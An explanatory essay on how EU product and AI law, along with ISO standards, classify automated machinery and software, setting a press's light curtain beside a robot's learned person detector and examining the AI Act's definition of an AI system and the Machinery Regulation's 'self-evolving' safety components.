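# How law and standards separate ordinary machinery from automation that exercises judgment

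## What the rules separate, and on what grounds

Regulators sort automated products into legal classes. The class determines which tests a manufacturer must run before selling a product, which documents it must keep, whether an outside body must examine the design, and whether a person must supervise the product in use. The manufacturer usually classifies the product first, and an assessor or a public authority may later dispute that classification. Most of these rules were written for machines whose behavior engineers could fully specify in advance. That is harder to do for software that learns from data, so legislators and standards bodies in the European Union and the United States have been adding classes for automation that seems to exercise something like judgment.

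Some metal presses have a light curtain, a row of light beams between the operator and the tool that stops the press when a hand breaks a beam. Fixed guards close off the sides that the curtain leaves open. An engineer can work out beforehand whether the curtain is safe enough. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the press needs a tenth of a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 20 centimetres from the tool, plus an allowance for how far a finger reaches before a beam detects it. The possible faults are few (a dead receiver, a relay that sticks, a worn brake), and a technician can test for each. Unless a part fails, the press will keep behaving as it did when it was tested.

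A robot arm that shares a floor with workers may use a camera in place of the curtain. Software classifies each image as "person" or "no person", and the arm stops when the result is "person". The brakes and wiring still need the same tests as the press. The classification is harder to test because nobody can list all the ways a person may look, such as crouching, half hidden by a pallet, or carrying a box that covers the face. The manufacturer can run the software on 100,000 labelled images of people and count the misses. If there are none, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 3 in 100,000, and even that holds only if the images were a random sample from the factory where the robot will work.

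So part of the safety work happens after the robot leaves the manufacturer. Someone has to notice if the software starts missing people in winter coats. After an accident, an investigator needs a record of the images and how the software classified them, since an inspection of the parts may find nothing broken. Someone on the factory floor also needs the power to stop the arm early enough to prevent or reduce harm, though how well people do this kind of monitoring has to be settled by evidence. A manufacturer can avoid much of this work by fencing the robot in, because the camera is then no longer needed to protect people and a mistake results in some lost production.

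The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. The curtain and the camera software both perform safety functions under this definition, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently must distinguish them on some other basis.

### Six criteria

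The rules for machinery, cars, medical devices and AI use six such facts as classification criteria, alone or in combination. Two of the six mostly concern general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products.

| Criterion | What decides the class | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technique used | How the developers built the product | EU machinery law singles out safety components whose behaviour machine learning produces or changes |
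| Intended purpose | The use the maker specifies in instructions, technical documents and sales material | The same pulse-reading app is a fitness gadget or a medical device, depending on what its maker sells it for |
| Human's share of the work | What people still do while the product runs | A driving feature changes level once the driver no longer has to watch the road |
| Consequences of failure | How badly an error can hurt someone | Diagnostic software whose error could kill goes into a higher EU class than software whose error would do slight harm |
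| Measured capability | What the system can do in tests | The European Commission can move a general-purpose model into a stricter class if it matches the most advanced ones |
| Training compute | How much arithmetic went into training | Above a set number of operations, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in that stricter class |

Most of these criteria don't distinguish the press from the robot. Their protective systems have the same purpose, an error in either can crush a hand, and no human takes part in either stop. Training compute is irrelevant to both. A capability test could favor either one, since the curtain is better at detecting every hand and the camera is better at telling a hand from a sheet of metal. The remaining criterion is technique, which is awkward to regulate because a clumsy set of hand-written rules for spotting people in images may well be more dangerous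 than a carefully trained network.

Measured capability is the only criterion based strictly on what a system can do, rather than on what it is for or how its developers made it. Compute describes how a system was made, but legislators use it as a proxy for capability because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model.

### From one scale to four functions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people and computers could divide the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale runs from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it without having to report back. The middle levels matter most for regulation. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time.

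In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the single scale into four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They argued that designers can automate each function to a different degree.

Public defibrillators show why it helps to consider each stage of automation separately. Pads on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity (acquiring). Software classifies the rhythm as one that a shock can treat or one that it cannot (analysing), and a recorded voice advises for or against a shock (deciding). A bystander presses the button (acting). On the ten-level scale this is a 5, since the device acts only if a human approves. The bystander can check that nobody is touching the patient but cannot read a heart rhythm, so a regulator who knew only the number might wrongly suppose that a human checks the decision. Some models deliver the shock without a button,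 which moves them up the scale although the diagnosis, the riskiest part of the software, is the same.

The single scale also fails to distinguish the press from the robot, giving both the same high number because neither involves a human at the moment of stopping. They differ in only one of the four functions, analysis, where the press registers a broken beam and the robot interprets an image. Critics also object to the scale's assumption that more automation always means less human control. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample, because they release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could while preserving the driver's ability to steer.

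Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and they still do. The SAE levels for driving automation are a similar scale, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has defined levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery in ISO 7334. That standard defines terms but sets no requirements, so a level has no legal effect until a law or contract attaches a duty to it.

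The newest scales are for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions with tools. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to agents in 2025. Their lowest level is for a system that can conduct a single automated task, and their highest is for one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. This scale mixes range of tasks with freedom from oversight, which are different things. The survey itself distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, which is how well it does on benchmarks. It finds, however, that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. That could badly mislead a regulator, because a very strong model has little autonomy if it asks permission at every step, and even a crude script has a good deal if it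 deletes files unprompted.

### Two ISO definitions of autonomy

Standards bodies do not agree on the meaning of "autonomy" either. ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A note adds that one can judge the degree of autonomy by the quality of decision-making and the independence from humans. Under this standard, every robot has some autonomy by definition.

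ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), an AI vocabulary that ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines "autonomous" much more narrowly. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal, or the area of use its designers meant it for, without anyone outside stepping in, controlling it or supervising it. A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", and one that operates under outside constraint is "heteronomous".

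The arm with the camera is autonomous under the robot vocabulary but automated and heteronomous under the AI vocabulary. To count as autonomous under the AI vocabulary, it would have to be able to drop its packing work and take up another goal on its own, which hardly any product on sale could do. The robot vocabulary, by contrast, defines autonomy so broadly that, read literally, it nearly covers the press, which also senses and acts without anyone's help.

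*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) divides definitions of autonomy into those about the absence of human oversight, where it puts ISO/IEC 22989, and those about the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment. Its own six-level scale is of the second kind and runs from a deterministic system that cannot adapt to one that modifies or replicates itself. The division seems slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 22989. A drainage pump that runs without oversight is still not autonomous by that standard, because it cannot change its goal.

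In philosophy, ethics and law, "autonomy" has long meant self-governance, as the University of Queensland explains in its material on autonomous systems, and people in regulatory debates misunderstand each other when they interpret the word differently. The AI vocabulary is closer to that older sense. A lawyer who reads "autonomous" in a robot maker's brochure may therefore imagine a far more self-governing machine than the one on sale. The two standards are unlikely to converge soon, since the draft of the next robot vocabulary, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the 2021 definition word for word.

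### What "judgment" could mean in law

If "autonomy" is too vague, a legislator might instead use "judgment", the everyday word for what the robot seems to exercise and the press does not. But "judgment" has at least three possible legal meanings, and which machines qualify depends on the meaning chosen.

Lawyers are most familiar with judgment as discretion within rules. A planning officer, for example, may lawfully grant or refuse the same application. A machine would have something similar if its instructions left several outputs equally permissible, as when a scheduling program picks one of many rotas that all respect the limits on working hours. The camera robot has no such discretion, because a person either is or isn't in front of it, and only one of its two possible outputs is correct.

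Judgment could instead mean behaviour that nobody specified. The robot's engineers chose the training images and the measure of success, but the boundary between "person" and "no person" came out of the training, and none of them could write it down. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, draws a similar line. Automatic systems react to a simple threshold value, as the light curtain does, and automation in general largely meant programming for every eventuality in advance. Engineers call the next step "autonomous". The EU AI Act leans towards this meaning too, since the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) find a degree of independence wherever a system generates an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". Taken alone, that phrase would cover even a pocket calculator, since nobody specifies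 in advance each sum it will display. Much therefore depends on whether the output or the rule behind it was left unspecified.

Judgment could also mean any choice that a human used to make. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, similarly defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function "formerly carried out by a human". This meaning fits the reason people want supervision, which is that someone who used to answer for a choice no longer makes it. But it also includes choices that people no longer want supervised. Lift attendants once judged by eye when to stop level with the floor, and nobody now demands human oversight of lift levelling. The light curtain also took over a choice from the operator who watched for hands. And the definition would exclude tasks that no human ever did, such as repricing a million airline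 seats every minute.

Of these meanings, only unspecified behaviour separates the press from the robot. But this test does not account for how much harm a system could do. A spam filter that learned from examples also behaves in ways nobody specified, and it seldom does anything worse than lose an email. A workable law has to combine this test with one based on purpose or consequences.

### How EU product law works

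Several of the EU regimes follow a common template. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) traces it to two 2008 acts that form the New Legislative Framework. Decision 768/2008/EC contains model provisions for laws on particular kinds of product, including rules on who may assess a product and by what procedure. Regulation 765/2008 covers accreditation, the official check that assessors are competent.

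Within this template, legislators write only the essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve. For machinery, these are set out in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to supply the technical detail, such as how to calculate the distance between a light curtain and the tool. Manufacturers apply these standards voluntarily, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a resolution on the framework, but they have a strong incentive to do so. If they follow such a standard, their product is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Otherwise, they must prove compliance some other way.

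Manufacturers show that a product complies through a conformity assessment, which for many products they can do themselves. Article 10 of the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to draw up technical documentation, carry out the assessment or commission it, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. The manufacturer must then keep the documentation available to the authorities for at least ten years. No official approves a self-assessed machine before sale, but authorities check products already on the market.

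For some riskier products the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has formally designated for the task. Article 6 contains the grounds for putting a category of machinery on the strictest list. The Commission first estimates the probability and severity of harm. If the inherent risk is serious, the category goes on that list when any one of four further conditions holds:

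- harmonised standards or common specifications for the relevant requirements are lacking;
- similar serious accidents keep recurring because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's precautions;
- manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and market checks have not cured it;
- the methods of assessing risk are uncertain for a new category or technology.

A category that poses a serious risk but meets none of the four conditions goes on a less strict list. The conditions about missing standards and uncertain methods could easily apply to a robot that relies on learned person detection. They hardly apply to the light curtain, which standards have covered for decades.

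New technology often arrives before its standards do. European standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still a long time for a product whose software may change several times a year. The proposal also clarifies the use of common specifications, a back-up for when full standards are not ready.

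Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, authorities may ask for the source code or programming logic in the manufacturer's file if they need either to check compliance. The Regulation uses "source code" to mean software in a form that humans can understand. For the press, that may be enough to explain every stop. The robot's code shows how an image passes through the network, but the boundary between "person" and "no person" lies in many numbers that training produced and no inspector can read. Article 3, which contains the Regulation's definitions, does not define "programming logic", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers those numbers.

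## Deciding whether software is an AI system

A company that wants to know what the EU AI Act requires of its product must first decide whether the product contains an AI system. Article 3(1) defines the term, and most of the Act's duties depend on that definition. The provider normally makes this decision itself, and a mistake can be expensive. The legal blog Data Protection Report puts the maximum fine at 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems.

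In its guidelines on the definition, the European Commission breaks Article 3(1) into seven elements:

1. the system is machine-based;
2. its designers meant it to operate with some level of autonomy;
3. it may adapt after deployment;
4. it has objectives, explicit or implicit;
5. it infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. the outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
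7. the outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Much of this wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member governments agreed on a very similar definition in 2023. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence, where it says that AI systems differ in how much of each they have. EU legislators moved both into the definition itself and made autonomy a condition that every AI system must meet, though they set no minimum level.

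The Commission's first draft of the Act instead listed techniques in an annex, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026). The list included general statistical procedures and optimisation as well as machine learning, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the annex. A recital in that draft named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a kind of machine learning. Recitals are the numbered explanations that open an EU law and guide its interpretation. The final Act doesn't mention logistic regression, and people have argued about the method's status ever since.

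### Elements that nearly all software meets

Six of the seven elements exclude very little. Any program is machine-based, and the Commission would accept even a biological computer. Every program has an objective if implicit ones count. The list of outputs is open-ended, and the outputs need only be able to influence something. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, points out that tax calculators, rule-based spell checkers and appointment schedulers can meet all four of these elements, although people don't traditionally consider them AI.

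The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Under the guidelines, a program that needs someone to type in its data still has some independence if it produces the output by itself. The Commission mentions a "reasonable degree" of independence at one point but gives no way to measure it. A crane that moves only while the operator holds a lever would presumably fail this test, but little software seems likely to.

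Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning in use, so the same input may later produce a different output. This element is optional because Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" adapt. A neural network that its developers froze before sale can still be an AI system.

### What it means to infer

Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on inference. Recital 12 uses the word for both the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mostly while the system is in use, and the capability to derive models or algorithms from data, which belongs mainly to development. Since any program obtains outputs, only the second meaning can separate AI from other software. The Commission also reads Article 3(1) as referring to development, and adds that an element need not be present in both development and use. A model that learned during development and now only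 applies a fixed formula can therefore still qualify.

Recital 12 names two kinds of techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded. It also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

The word "solely" limits the exclusion for rule-based software to rules that people worked out themselves. If a bank manager decides to refuse any loan above five times the applicant's income, a program that applies this rule is not an AI system. But suppose the bank trains a model on past loans, and a programmer then writes the results into ordinary software as if-then rules. This software also contains only rules, but people did not work them out alone. An inspector who read only the code could easily mistake one program for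 the other, and would need the development records to tell them apart. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI systems?* that excluding rule-based software could invite this kind of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses its product's form to escape the law.

Expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, are harder to classify. People define all the rules, yet the recital's second family seems to include these systems. Data Protection Report calls this a contradiction.

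The two passages may be compatible if the recital excludes only rules that a computer carries out directly, and software that reasons from rules to new conclusions counts as AI. For example, one rule in a medical expert system might link a fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another might link suspected meningitis to an urgent spinal tap. The program combines them and recommends a spinal tap for a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, though no expert wrote a rule linking those symptoms to the procedure.

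### The Commission's four exclusions

The European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can "infer in a narrow manner":

- optimisation aids, such as a learned model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating how clouds behave;
- basic data processing, such as a database query, an ordinary spreadsheet or a dashboard of sales figures;
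- classical heuristics, which are hand-written rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly;
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The reasons behind the examples conflict, though each example seems sensible on its own. The Commission's example of classical heuristics is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm. The program looks several moves ahead and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always finds the best reply. It scores positions with a formula that programmers wrote, which might give nine points for a queen and five for a rook. The Commission does not count the program as an AI system because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data.

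Expert systems don't learn from data either, yet the same guidelines list them as AI techniques, along with "search and optimisation methods", which include minimax. The reading that keeps expert systems within the definition doesn't justify excluding the chess program, because its programmers never wrote down which move to play in each position. The guidelines are also inconsistent about expert systems. They give early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

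Age is another doubtful ground for excluding software from the definition. For optimisation aids, the Commission treats having been "used in consolidated manner for many years" as a possible sign of basic data processing. Yet its example of supervised learning is a spam filter, and email providers have used learning spam filters for more than twenty years. Data Protection Report offers the charitable explanation that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet. That might justify lighter duties for old methods, but it hardly shows that they don't infer, and familiar methods can still lead to unfair treatment.

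The exclusion for simple prediction covers any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exempt an elaborate neural network that predicts no better than an average, so a developer could avoid the law by building a system that performs poorly. Anyone classifying a product would also first have to test a simple rule on the same data.

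The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected to both grounds the day after the Commission first published the guidelines. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) describes the argument from long use as "bizarre". It also identifies a conflict with the Act, because Recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, while the Commission writes that some models can infer without going beyond it. The Commission kept the criticised passages in the version it formally adopted in July 2025.

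### Three cases

The table applies the seven elements to a thermostat with fixed rules, a logistic regression that scores loan applicants, and a neural network that detects people, like the one in the robot's camera software.

| Element | Thermostat | Loan scoring | Person detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-based | Yes, if electronic | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts in use (optional) | No | Usually not | Usually not |
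| Objective | Keep the room near 20 degrees | Estimate the risk of default | Tell people from everything else |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Output | Heating on or off | A score | "Person" or "no person" |
| Can influence an environment | Warms the room | Affects who gets a loan | Stops the arm |
| AI system? | No | Uncertain, probably yes | Yes |

The thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A person chose both numbers, so the thermostat does not meet the definition's inference requirement, though it meets every other compulsory one. The same is true of the light curtain on the press.

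The answer is less certain if the thermostat sets its own schedule. A thermostat that averages the times the household turned up the heating last week is close to the Commission's example of simple prediction. One that trains a model on weather, occupancy and heating records is probably an AI system. The guidelines contain no test for designs in between.

The neural network is the easiest case. The Commission lists image classifiers trained on labelled pictures among its examples of AI systems. The network learned its rule for telling a person from a pallet in training, and it still counts as an AI system even though it stopped learning before the robot left the factory.

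The definition fails when applied to loan scoring. A logistic regression multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the total *z* into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the starting value is −2 and each late payment adds 0.8, an applicant with no late payments has an estimated risk of 12%, and one with two has an estimated risk of 40%. People choose the form of the equation, and a computer searches for the weights that best fit the record of past loans.

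Lenders often convert the weights into a scorecard. In an example that Poretschkin prints, an applicant gets 8 points for having no payments between 30 and 59 days late, and loses 13 for having one. An applicant with a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 loses 3. The scorecard looks like a set of human rules because a clerk could add up the points with a pencil, but hardly anyone would write by hand a rule that gives 2 points to an applicant whose income is missing and 0 to one who reports an income of 6,000.

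The dispute is mostly about one sentence in paragraph 42 of the guidelines. It excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Many people in finance would like to read this as an exemption for regression itself. Data Protection Report notes that lenders and insurers commonly use these methods, so that reading would take many systems out of the high-risk rules.

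Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission more likely meant tools that speed up the fitting of a regression. The ICCL reaches a similar conclusion from paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a calculation run faster from adjustments to a decision-making model. The ICCL argues that a regression used to decide who qualifies for a benefit belongs in the second category and so falls within the Act.

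Another difficulty is that regression is not really an optimisation method. Fitting a regression involves optimisation, because the computer minimises a measure of error, but so does training a neural network. An exemption on that basis would cover most of machine learning.

Poretschkin grades learning systems by how much of the rule comes from data. At level 0 people fix the whole rule. At level 1 people fix the form of a formula and its numbers come from data, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2 data also determine which of the structures that people laid out beforehand is used, for example which facts about an applicant to use. Systems at level 3, such as decision trees, build the structure itself from data, and neural networks at level 4 also learn how to represent their input. If paragraph 42 exempts regression, level 1 is outside the definition, levels 3 and 4 are inside, and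 level 2 is unclear. If it doesn't, the definition may start at level 1.

Under these levels, the law could classify two banks' identical scorecards differently if analysts chose the variables at one bank and software selected them from the data at the other. An assessor would therefore have to examine the whole development process, as Poretschkin recommends, not just the finished scorecard. The framework also covers only systems that learn, so it cannot be used to classify expert systems or chess programs.

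SPIDeRR is a logistic regression that estimates a person's chance of having a rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose its variables, and its weights stay fixed after training. Villalobos-Quesada assessed it against all seven elements of the definition and could not firmly conclude whether it is an AI system. She found inference and some autonomy during development, but little or none of either in the finished system, which only does calculations that a person could do by hand.

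The guidelines seem to support inclusion more strongly than this result suggests. Under them, a program that turns manual inputs into an output by itself is autonomous enough, and inference need not continue after development. By those criteria, SPIDeRR is an AI system unless one of the four exclusions applies, and Villalobos-Quesada found that none clearly matched.

By the same reasoning, a loan-scoring regression is more likely than not an AI system, because its weights were not defined solely by people. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it would be odd for legislators to name that use while exempting one of the main methods lenders use for it. A lender could reply that a draft of the Act named logistic regression and legislators chose not to keep the reference. The question will remain uncertain until a court decides it.

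### Whether a vague definition is worth its cost

The best defence of the imprecise definition is that a precise one would not work. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, a law firm's commentary, compares AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with the arcade game Frogger. Everyone can tell which of the two is AI, but there is no clear dividing line between them because the complexity of programs increases gradually. The law tolerates similar grey areas elsewhere, such as the boundary between an idea and its expression, which is all that copyright protects. A definition tied to particular techniques would also soon become outdated. The Commission likewise warns against applying the definition mechanically and considers an exhaustive list impossible.

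This is a good argument for leaving some borderline cases open, especially techniques that nobody has invented yet. It is much weaker for logistic regression, which statisticians have understood for decades and lenders use every day. Legislators could have explicitly included or excluded logistic regression without limiting how the definition applies to future technology.

The uncertainty causes practical problems. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has seen overly cautious readings of the definition, and that a Dutch non-profit advises organisations to "err on the side of caution". Some member states, including the Netherlands, have published their own guidance, so authorities in different countries may come to treat the same product differently.

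Meinel and colleagues propose using "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity to identify AI systems. One of their borderline cases is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It shows that fairly simple software can have serious consequences. Controllability is closer to the reason for supervising such systems than complexity is, but it would also need a threshold. A bank can easily inspect and change a credit scorecard, for example, while the applicant has no control over it.

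### What the courts may add

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025), the Commission says they are designed to "evolve over time". The July 2025 text is still current, and the Court has not yet ruled on Article 3(1). Even after the 2026 amendments to the Act, duties that move into laws on particular products may still depend on whether the product contains an AI system.

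As far as Smith (2026) could establish in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, two references from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria are the first to put the Act before the Court of Justice. One concerns a mobile phone company's automatically generated bills. The Bulgarian court asks whether Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, entitles a customer to learn how the algorithm calculated the bill (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The court does not ask whether the billing software is an AI system, which it almost certainly isn't if it only multiplies minutes by a tariff.

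The other case, described in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, bears more directly on the definition. It arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The Bulgarian court asks whether a high-risk AI system includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". If automated outcomes alone were enough, inference would not be required, and the thermostat would be an AI system too. The Court of Justice could correct that assumption, but it may never reach the question. Smith thinks neither case can succeed under Article 86 for now, partly because of when the relevant provisions begin to apply.

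A credit scorecard that fell outside the AI Act would still be subject to data protection law. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that automatically producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly on" the score. The ruling depended on how the lender used the score, not on the statistical method behind it.

Data Protection Report advises companies applying the AI Act to set aside obvious non-AI tools, such as word processors, and then consider how a tool is used before asking whether it meets the definition of an AI system. If the Act might prohibit the practice, the blog advises focusing on that question, because arguing that the tool is not an AI system may achieve little when the practice probably raises serious risks under other laws too. If the use might be high-risk or subject to transparency duties, the company should then ask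 whether the tool falls outside the definition. A lender that follows this order will first find that credit scoring is on the high-risk list, and can then decide how far to rely on one unclear sentence in guidelines that do not bind courts.

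## Classifying a machine

Until 20 January 2027, companies that sell machines in the European Union must follow Directive 2006/42/EC, the Machinery Directive. The Directive singles out dangerous products by hazard, and its Annex IV lists those that need a stricter assessment, such as circular saws, hand-loaded metal presses and devices that detect people. According to Recital 54 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Directive on that date, products were listed because of the risk from their use or foreseeable misuse, or because of their "critical protective function". When sold separately, the press's light curtain and the robot's camera both count as devices that detect people.

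The Directive has no category for machines that learn or that work without an operator. It assumes that every mobile machine has a driver, who may ride on it, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. In 2020 the European Commission reported that product safety law had gaps for AI and robotics, and legislators wrote the new Regulation partly to fill them.

### Four questions for the manufacturer

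The Regulation keeps a list based on hazard and adds entries based on technique. A manufacturer can classify a product by answering four questions:

1. Is it machinery?
2. Does any part of it perform a safety function?
3. Does that part have self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning?
4. Which part of Annex I, if any, covers the product, and who must therefore assess it?

Machinery is, roughly, a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. A robot arm sold without a gripper or a task usually does not qualify, because it cannot perform a specific application by itself. Under the Machinery Regulation, such an arm is partly completed machinery, and the company that builds it into a packing cell becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine. A product that lacks only its application software still counts as machinery. Cars, aircraft,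 farm tractors and most household appliances fall under other laws.

The light curtain and the person-detecting camera both perform a safety function, but the Regulation reserves the term "safety component" for parts that are sold separately, that endanger people if they fail, and that the machine does not need to work. Software alone can qualify. A camera system that the cell's manufacturer develops in-house does not qualify, so Annex I has one entry for learning safety components and another for learning safety systems embedded in a machine.

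Both entries are in Part A of Annex I, the stricter of its two lists, and both require "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For anything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, even if it has followed every available standard. The manufacturer can have the body examine a specimen of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit. Part B contains 19 hazard-based categories, including hand-loaded metal presses above a certain speed and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they have followed harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. They assess unlisted machines themselves, whether or not they have followed such standards.

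In its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises its members to assess only the embedded learning system. For the packing robot, they would examine the camera and its software and leave the arm to the manufacturer. This keeps costs down, but whether the camera protects anyone also depends on how fast the arm moves and how quickly it stops. The manufacturer has to assess that interaction itself, and there may be no outside check before sale.

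### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a safety system that keeps learning on the factory floor. But most developers stop training before sale, as the makers of the robot's camera did, and people disagree about whether the phrase also covers models that no longer learn.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the Regulation covers learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place, because a trained model can be unpredictable even when its parameters are fixed. Intertek is a commercial certifier that sells services for the Regulation, so it stands to gain from a broad reading. It also appeals to "expert interpretations" without naming an expert, so the argument has to be judged on the text of the law.

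The best support for the narrow reading is Recital 55 of the Machinery Regulation, which confines mandatory outside assessment to self-evolving systems and excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, and the prefix "self-" describes it poorly because engineers ran the training and chose when to stop. Other passages describe changes after sale. Recital 12 mentions machines that can learn to perform new actions, and Annex III requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of an "intended evolution" of behaviour over the product's life.

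Defenders of the broad reading can point to Recital 54, which justifies the two entries by citing the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A network depends on its training data and is hard to inspect whether or not it is still learning. They can also argue that Recital 55 excludes only software that meets both of its conditions, and that nobody programmed a network's boundary between "person" and "no person".

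The broad reading also has support because the narrow one leaves the two entries almost empty. Annex III forbids any change that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Few manufacturers could show that a person detector that retrains itself in use will never make such a change. Legislators would then have put two categories on the strict list for products that hardly anyone could lawfully sell. This argument is fairly strong, although legislators sometimes write rules for technology they expect later. The Regulation's purpose favors including frozen models, but its ordinary wording favors leaving them out, so a court could reasonably go either way.

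Manufacturers have little official help. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a supplier of compliance software, tracks its progress. The Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even a finished chapter would not settle the dispute, because the guide will be purely supportive, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) left binding interpretation to the Court of Justice.

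How much depends on the answer varies with the way the manufacturer supplies the camera.

| Product | If frozen models count | If they do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light curtain, sold separately | Part B: self-assessment if standards cover it | The same |
| Person-detecting camera, sold separately | Part A: notified body | Part B: notified body unless standards cover it |
| The same camera, developed in-house for the cell | Part A: notified body for the camera system | Probably unlisted: self-assessment |

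Under both readings, the camera sold separately currently needs assessment by a notified body unless harmonised standards cover its learned software. In April 2025 the chairman of a standards committee asked whether manufacturers would be exempt if standards for Part B products came late, and the European Commission replied that the law did not allow an exemption. For the in-house camera, the choice of reading determines whether anyone outside the company examines the system before sale. Oddly, under the narrow reading, a specialist in person detection who sells cameras would face stricter checks than a robot builder making its first one. Until a court rules, a cautious manufacturer should probably plan for a notified body.

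### Grounds for putting a category on the list

The Commission can add categories to Annex I, remove them or move them between its parts. The factors it must weigh under Article 6 suit conventional machines well. They include how many people the machine could hurt, how often and for how long they are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm and whether an injury would be reversible. For safety components, the Commission also considers how likely a failure is to have serious consequences. Its evidence comes largely from accidents over at least the preceding four years, near misses and defects that authorities find in products on sale.

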